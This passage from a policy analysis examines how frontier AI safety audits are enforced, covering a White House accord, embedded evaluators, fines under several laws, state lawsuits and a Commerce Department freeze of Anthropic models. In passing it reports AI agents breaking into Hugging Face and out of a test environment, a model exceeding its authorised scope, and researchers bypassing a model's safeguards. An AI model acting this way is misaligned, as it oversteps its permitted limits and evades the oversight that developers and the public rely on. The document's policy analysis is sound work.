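Companies also have a wide choice of auditor. The Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The FRONTIER Act would at least have the Commerce Department license the assessors.

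### What the official in charge has done

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Force's main task as a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

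CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

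These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the White House announced no date for a first audit report, so a board committee that meets in January may have little to review beyond the auditor's contract. The White House also announced no consequence for a bad report.

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate the department's AI cases and be its main contact with Clayton's Force. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating compliance measures. Prosecutors might eventually consider how a company responded to its audits, but the department has not promised this.

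Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine or expel a brokerage, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to be members. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body could keep operating, so an AI equivalent of FINRA would probably need a similar law.

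### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside researchers work inside the company, as Amodei proposed in September. These embedded evaluators can catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. A test shortly before release could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which hopes to do more of this work itself, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

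Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators the most access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest.

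OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The table sets out four of the arrangements at the two companies.

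| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
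| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

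METR's terms at Anthropic improve on what the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't suppress a conclusion, and METR can tell readers when it thinks a redaction goes too far.

Under a more troubling restriction in its terms at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning from the monitoring system, and no document records the warning. OpenAI could decline to attest to this, and Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip,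 but it also weakens the evidence that auditors most need to get from people rather than documents.

None of the companies' announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model, or requires the company to respond to a finding by a particular date. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

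It would be reasonable to let outside evaluators require a decision at a higher level of the company. For example, an evaluator could have the right to put a serious finding before the board committee within two days, and to disclose publicly that it had done so. Directors could not later claim they were unaware of the finding. The company would keep the final say. There are good reasons not to give six visiting researchers a veto, since they could be wrong and were not elected or licensed to run a company.

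### How far the companies have kept the pledge

By December 2026, Anthropic had partly carried out its pledge. Its partnership with METR was in place, but the company described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. OpenAI had done less. Mowshowitz welcomes its choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible because the Accord demands much less.

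OpenAI's agreements also cover a limited period. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. If that period began when OpenAI signed, it will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI can then decide whether to invite Apollo back.

The teams are also small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, he says, have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people can still discover something important, but if they find nothing, they may not have reached the right part of the company.

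Money may compromise some evaluators. Anthropic will pay directly for work by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. A harsh report could damage the companies' joint business, even though Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, which would avoid this conflict if the non-profits can raise enough.

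Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, a written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would help.

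### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also promise a specific consequence in its safety framework. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, which was one of the strongest promises in the industry.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. METR has reviewed several of these reports.

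Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious because a pause by one company prevents the harm its own model might do but doesn't stop a rival from building something similar a few months later.

The argument is weaker for dangers that come from a company's own failings. If an auditor finds that intruders could copy Anthropic's newest weights, a pause in training more capable models would limit what they could steal, whatever OpenAI or Google did. A pause would also limit the danger from a model that escapes its developer's control during internal use. A narrower policy could have kept the pause for such failings and dropped it only where a rival would soon create the same risk anyway.

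Under the old policy, an auditor who found the safeguards inadequate could point to Anthropic's promise to pause. Now Anthropic would first have to decide whether its lead over competitors was large enough to pause, and a company in a close race will rarely conclude that it is.

Developers could meet the competitive objection by agreeing to pause together, but such an agreement might break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warns that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

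The Illinois law may also discourage companies from making such promises. From 2028, large developers will have to follow the frameworks that the Act requires. If a framework included a pledge to pause, that pledge would become legally enforceable, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a developer giving up a release over safety involved no independent audit. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September.

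The decision is evidence that a company's promise can work, since OpenAI gave up a planned product launch without an order from a court or regulator. But OpenAI designed the test, decided what counted as failure and chose the consequence, so the case offers little evidence of how it would treat an adverse finding from an outsider, which it could dispute or blame on a misunderstanding.

The timing may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and another incident would have been very damaging. The company might be less cautious after a quiet year. The known cases also probably make voluntary restraint look more reliable than it is, because the public is more likely to hear about a model that a company holds back than about one it sells despite a failed test.

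### Withholding models from UK AISI

In late September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new models from UK AISI. The reports do not suggest that either company was trying to hide a failing.

The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story that Kelly (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official described this as the government's policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier in the year, the US government had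 temporarily blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, on the ground that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Greek outlet enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

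UK AISI still has some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But because it depends on companies' goodwill, it has no remedy when one withholds a model. The loss is greater if UK AISI would have been the second examiner, because its tests might have caught something the American ones missed.

### When a company will act against its own interest

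Companies' promises can take effect faster than laws. Trump and the companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's September proposal, and METR's team had access to Anthropic about two weeks later, while the Illinois audit duty will begin nearly 18 months after the governor signed it into law. A developer can also withdraw its own model within hours without first proving anything to a court, although it can abandon a promise just as quickly.

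A developer's engineers know its models better than any outsider and can often find the best repair, which is another reason to leave decisions to the developer. Their expertise is a good reason to let them propose the repair, but a much weaker one for letting the company decide whether to pay for it, because that decision depends on how much risk other people should bear.

Concern for its reputation is supposed to make a company act on a bad audit even if no law requires it to. A company that ignores the audit may lose customers and investors. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate when that risk would be enough.

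Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in a model that is ready for release. The repair would take two months and cost the developer $600 million, at $300 million for each month of delay. Releasing the model without the repair carries a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the developer $4 billion and other people $20 billion. The developer's expected loss from an incident is $200 million, so it expects to save money by releasing the model, while other people bear an expected loss of $1 billion.

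Publication could change the company's decision. If customers would cancel $500 million of business on learning that the company had ignored the finding, the expected cost of releasing the model would be $700 million, and the company would do better to wait. But if heavy redactions kept the customers behind half of that business from learning of the problem, the expected cost would fall to $450 million and the company would release the model.

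On these figures, the developer would repair the model if METR published the finding clearly, but not if an auditor reported it only to a board committee under the Accord. Concern for reputation is therefore most effective when the evaluator controls publication. But the more a published finding could hurt a company, the more the company gains by choosing a friendly evaluator or excluding awkward parts of its business from the evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

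The Accord's signatories could address some of this in the minimum standards they have promised for 31 January 2027. They could agree that the auditor will publish a summary of every serious adverse finding within 30 days, and that the company will restrict the affected model until the auditor confirms that the problem is fixed. A company that disagreed with the finding could still refuse to restrict the model, but its board committee would have to publish the reasons and name the directors who voted to refuse.

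## Fines and court orders

If a company will not act on a bad audit, a government can fine it or ask a court to make it act. Lawmakers first have to decide what to punish. They could penalise a developer for having no audit, for hiding or misstating the result, for breaking its own framework, or for having inadequate safeguards. This choice can matter more than the size of the fine, because a company with dangerously weak safeguards may have done nothing that the law punishes.

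### What each law punishes

Under Illinois SB 315, a large developer can be fined if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, has no independent audit, does not report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue.

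California's SB 53 has almost the same list without the audit, and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

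The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested, such as a restriction on a model. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

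The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Violations by large developers would include having no compliance audit and failing to follow their own framework. Very large developers could also be fined for having no IVO, denying their IVO access, or misrepresenting something important in their reply to its assessment.

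| Law | Having no audit | Hiding or misstating results | Breaking one's own framework | Inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Punished | Punished | Punished | Not punished |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | False statements about risk or the framework punished | Punished | Not punished |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No audit required | False statements punished | Punished | Not punished |
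| EU AI Act | No routine audit, but refusing an evaluation is punished | Misleading the Commission punished | Not punished in itself | Punished |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Punished | Partly punished | Punished | Not punished in itself |

The federal bill is weaker than Illinois law on misstated audit results. It bans knowingly inaccurate statements only in the transparency reports that accompany new models. If a developer published a flattering summary of a damning compliance audit, the government would have to argue that the document did not count as a summary of the findings. Illinois law expressly punishes false statements about compliance with the framework, and the same summary could qualify as one.

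The bill's section on adequacy assessments has another gap. Developers would have to show the unredacted assessment to the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General on request, but the House text does not list this duty among those that carry a fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order disclosure, but a developer that wanted to hide something in the assessment would lose little by waiting for the order.

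### What an adverse report proves

The American laws generally treat an adverse compliance audit as evidence of a violation and an adverse adequacy assessment as no violation, but there are exceptions to both rules.

In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, but fines apply only to the five listed failings. Section 10 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that skipped the review could receive an adverse finding, but this is not one of the listed failings. Refusing the auditor access isn't expressly listed either, although the attorney general could argue that an audit without access does not satisfy the Act.

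A favourable audit report is not a defence against a fine. The auditor may conclude that a developer "substantially complied", but the penalty clause does not contain the word "substantially", so one missed safety test could be a punishable breach of the framework even if the auditor considered it too minor to affect the overall conclusion. The court would consider the severity of the breach when setting the fine.

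An adverse adequacy assessment could also reveal a violation. If the Commerce Department's minimum requirements included a workable plan for protecting model weights, and an IVO found that a developer's framework had none, the developer would have violated those requirements. In the EU, an expert's finding of inadequate cybersecurity would be direct evidence of a legal breach.

The assessment also changes what a company can honestly say. Suppose an IVO tells a developer in March that its safeguards against bioweapons misuse are inadequate, and in April the developer tells the public that they are robust. Illinois law excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the March assessment would make that excuse much harder to use. The developer could still say that it disagreed with the IVO and explain why, and the law should allow that.

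### The fines compared with revenue

Most of these fines are tiny for the companies they target. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The figure comes from a single unnamed source, but most of the fines would still be tiny if it were wrong by half.

| Maximum fine | Equivalent at $65 billion a year |
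|---|---|
| Illinois, for not filing a company disclosure statement: $1,000 a day | Half a second of revenue for each day |
| California, or a first violation in Illinois or New York: $1 million | 8 minutes of revenue |
| A later violation in Illinois or New York: $3 million | 24 minutes of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million a day | About 0.6% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual turnover | About $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue |

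The EU figure overstates the maximum fine for a fast-growing company, because the Commission would base the fine on turnover from the previous financial year. If revenue had grown fivefold since then, the maximum would be 0.6% of current annual revenue instead of 3%.

The Illinois fine may be smaller than the price of an audit. If an auditor charged $3 million, a developer that skipped its first audit and paid the maximum fine of $1 million would save $2 million. The fine would therefore give the developer little reason to hire an auditor. It would probably hire one anyway, because openly ignoring the law would alarm customers and invite worse trouble.

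### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount of the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test that would delay a release by 30 days, and the delay would cost the company 10% of its revenue during that time. If its revenue is $65 billion a year, it would take in $5.34 billion in 30 days, so skipping the test would gain it about $534 million.

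The Illinois fine would not deter this even if punishment were certain, because a developer that paid $3 million would keep more than 99% of the gain. To remove all of it, the attorney general would need to prove 178 separate violations at the maximum rate.

The daily fine in the federal bill would come closer to offsetting the developer's gain but would still fall short. If the violation lasted for the 30 days that the test should have taken, the maximum fine would be $30 million. If it lasted a year, until the next compliance audit, the fine would reach $365 million. The developer would break even only after 534 days of continuous violation, and only if punishment were certain.

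The maximum EU fine of $1.95 billion would deter the developer if the chance of paying it were above about 27%. That is achievable but difficult, because several things have to happen. Suppose an examiner has an 80% chance of discovering the missing test, the Commission then has a 50% chance of imposing the maximum fine, and the fine has a 70% chance of surviving an appeal. The combined chance is 28%, which is just enough. If the examiner's chance were only 50%, the combined chance would fall to 17.5% and the developer would skip the test.

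Better audits therefore deter much more when the fine is large. In this example, raising the examiner's chance of discovery from 50% to 80% increases the expected EU fine by about $205 million. With the same chances of enforcement and appeal, it would increase the expected fine for a first violation in Illinois by $105,000. Illinois will have routine audits, but the EU does not have them despite its larger fines.

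These sums probably overstate what a developer gains by cheating. It gains only the profit it would otherwise have lost, not the full revenue, and some customers would have bought a month later anyway. If the developer kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it would gain $214 million, and an 11% chance of the maximum EU fine would be enough to offset that. The maximum fines in Illinois and California would still be far too small.

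The chance of punishment also depends on who can sue. Under the federal bill, both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports could seek fines, so a developer could face a state case even if the federal administration favored it. But a federal case would put a state's case over the same violations on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore block the states' cases by suing the company itself and settling for a small sum.

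### Why not simply raise the fines?

A legislature could set the maximum fine at a share of revenue, as the EU does. If it expected half of violations to be caught and punished, a fine of about $1.07 billion would cancel the $534 million gain in the example. That is 1.6% of annual revenue of $65 billion. A percentage would also be fairer to smaller developers, which a fixed fine of that size could bankrupt.

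Larger fines for developers that break their own frameworks would give them an even stronger reason to promise less. A company might replace "we will test every model for 30 days" with "we will conduct appropriate testing".

It would be better to attach the largest fines to acts that a developer cannot excuse by changing its own framework, such as lying about a result, refusing an auditor access or having no audit. Violating a framework should carry a large fine only where the government sets a minimum standard that the developer cannot weaken. The federal bill would provide for such standards, but it would apply the same fine of $1 million a day to nearly every violation.

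### More inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, which tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often but seldom punishes more. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to roughly double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories, and compared these with factories inspected as usual.

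The extra inspections produced more paperwork, including more citations for breaking pollution limits, but did not lead the regulator to impose more of its costly penalties, such as closing a plant. The factories' compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Part of the explanation is that the extra inspections were assigned at random. The regulator reserved heavy penalties mainly for extreme polluters, and its own staff were quite good at guessing which plants these were, so the random inspections found fewer of them. Inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones.

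Together with the earlier Gujarat experiment, this suggests that accurate information helps when it reaches someone prepared to act on it. Illinois will require a yearly audit of every large developer, and many of these audits may end in a published list of deviations and no lawsuit. If so, developers will learn that deviations carry little penalty. Because there are so few frontier developers, which part of a company the auditors examine matters much more than which company they visit. Auditors should be free to follow a suspicion about, say, weight security instead of spreading their time evenly over ten topics.

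Public findings could still affect AI companies more than the citations affected the factories, because a chemical plant in Gujarat loses few customers when an inspector cites it.

### The accusation against OpenAI under SB 53

A dispute in California shows how the rule that developers must follow their own frameworks might work. In September 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

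In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework that the law requires. It said it would assess each new model in four areas (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and give it a risk tier from one to three for each area. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has promised to apply. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them.

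OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. This omission matters because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July.

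The public facts support the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers, but they don't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally, or a court might accept the older assessments as equivalent for three of the four areas. A compliance auditor with access to internal files could probably determine in a day whether OpenAI had assigned tiers, but California doesn't require an audit.

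Only California's attorney general can take the matter to court. As of the September report, OpenAI denied the accusation, and the matter was unresolved. If the attorney general sued and proved three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. OpenAI would probably care more about a ruling that it had broken its own safety rules, since plaintiffs and regulators elsewhere would quote the ruling for years.

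### Florida asks a court to halt development

A court order can cost a company far more than any of these fines. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County, alleging that they released ChatGPT knowing it was harmful (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the claims include product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices, and that Florida wants civil penalties and changes to the product. The case went to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to the state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

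On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet that is sympathetic to the request, lists the main demands:

- OpenAI could not develop new models until it had "third-party approved safety guardrails" covering training and automated cyberattacks.
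- It would have to keep minors off ChatGPT.
- It could not market ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable.
- It could not give ChatGPT human-like attributes or let it prolong conversations by offering more information after an answer.

Existing models could stay in use. Press accounts differ on whether the first demand would stop OpenAI from building new models or only from releasing them. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* cites Bloomberg Law, which describes the demand as requiring approval before release, while other outlets describe a halt to development. The difference matters because OpenAI could keep training a model for months under a ban on release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before any release.

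Granting the request would in effect impose an audit requirement on one company. The judge would have to decide who could approve the guardrails, what standard they should apply, and what would happen if two qualified assessors disagreed. Congress and the Illinois legislature have struggled with the same questions, and a county judge hearing a single case has less time and expertise to answer them.

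Florida also has to persuade the judge that the order is urgent. Courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the claimant is likely to win, money could not repair the harm done before the case is decided, and the order would serve the public interest. The state's motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and an incident involving an Australian government health system. But much of the June lawsuit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. An order keeping minors off the service fits those claims well, but a halt to all new models is harder to justify on the same evidence. An order that reached OpenAI's work in other states would raise further constitutional objections.

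An independent adequacy assessment would have been very useful to the judge. Without one, Florida has to rely on reported incidents and the company's own warnings about AI. If an IVO had told OpenAI that its containment was inadequate, the state could use that finding to show that the danger was real and that the company knew about it. Adverse assessments will probably first matter in court as this kind of evidence, whatever fines the safety statutes set.

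The latest coverage, including Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* from October, reports no ruling on the injunction. OpenAI said it would work with Florida and other states on policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". That is a reasonable point about the halt in development, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. It is weaker against a ban on misleading advertising, which every company already has to obey.

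Texas filed a similar suit in October. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and wants an injunction and financial penalties. Consumer-protection penalties can grow much larger than those in the AI safety laws, because a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 such violations, the maximum would be $1 billion, although judges often award far less.

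The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations might prevent orders like the one Florida wants. As introduced, the ban would cover any requirement to obtain outside approval before developing or releasing a model, but not generally applicable laws. OpenAI could argue that the ban covers Florida's demand for third-party approval, and Florida could reply that it is enforcing an ordinary consumer law. The ban would be much less likely to block Florida's demand to keep children off ChatGPT, because it also exempts rules that protect minors.

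### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It had already been under way for weeks, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). These reports describe an open investigation, with no complaint against any company.

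The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it usually negotiates an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks those rules.

Those penalties can be large. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. The payment was 5,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

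The case gives less reason for confidence in auditors. The 2012 order required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Facebook paid for the assessment, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were operating effectively. The assessment covered a period in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from tens of millions of users. The FTC opened the investigation that led to the fine only after newspapers exposed the affair in 2018.

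An FTC order against an AI developer could require outside assessments of its safety claims, with large penalties for misleading the assessor. This would be a stronger sanction than any US AI safety statute provides, and it would not need a new law. But the commission's chairman also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is working with the same companies on the voluntary Accord. He could use the investigation to make them keep their promises, or decide that the promises make a case unnecessary.

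## Suspending a model's development or release

A fine leaves a dangerous model running, while an order to stop the model removes the danger sooner but also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. No US statute expressly lets an agency suspend an AI model because its safeguards are inadequate, though the FRONTIER Act would create that power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect. This is the only clear case so far of a government stopping a leading AI model after an outsider found a security flaw.

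### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

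Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic about this first. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon was not an independent auditor. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and develops competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to want it held back.

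At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. If officials did not already know about this problem, they would have learned of it from a short conversation beforehand.

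Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) set out the company's objections that evening. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the weaknesses it had seen were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models too. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

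The government's motives are still unclear. Semafor reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) calls this curious, because officials would plausibly have told Anthropic and the company's statement does not mention it. Anthropic was also in litigation with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The administration said the freeze was unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two in a public post. Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). If they asked before sending the letter, the company had more warning than its statement suggests.

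### The terms on which the freeze ended

The government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the department had to act within 90 minutes. But this is Anthropic's account, and outsiders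 have little to check it against. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

Anthropic agreed to do much more than repair one flaw. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Lutnick's letter recorded the company's commitments to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report any malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of compute for government research.

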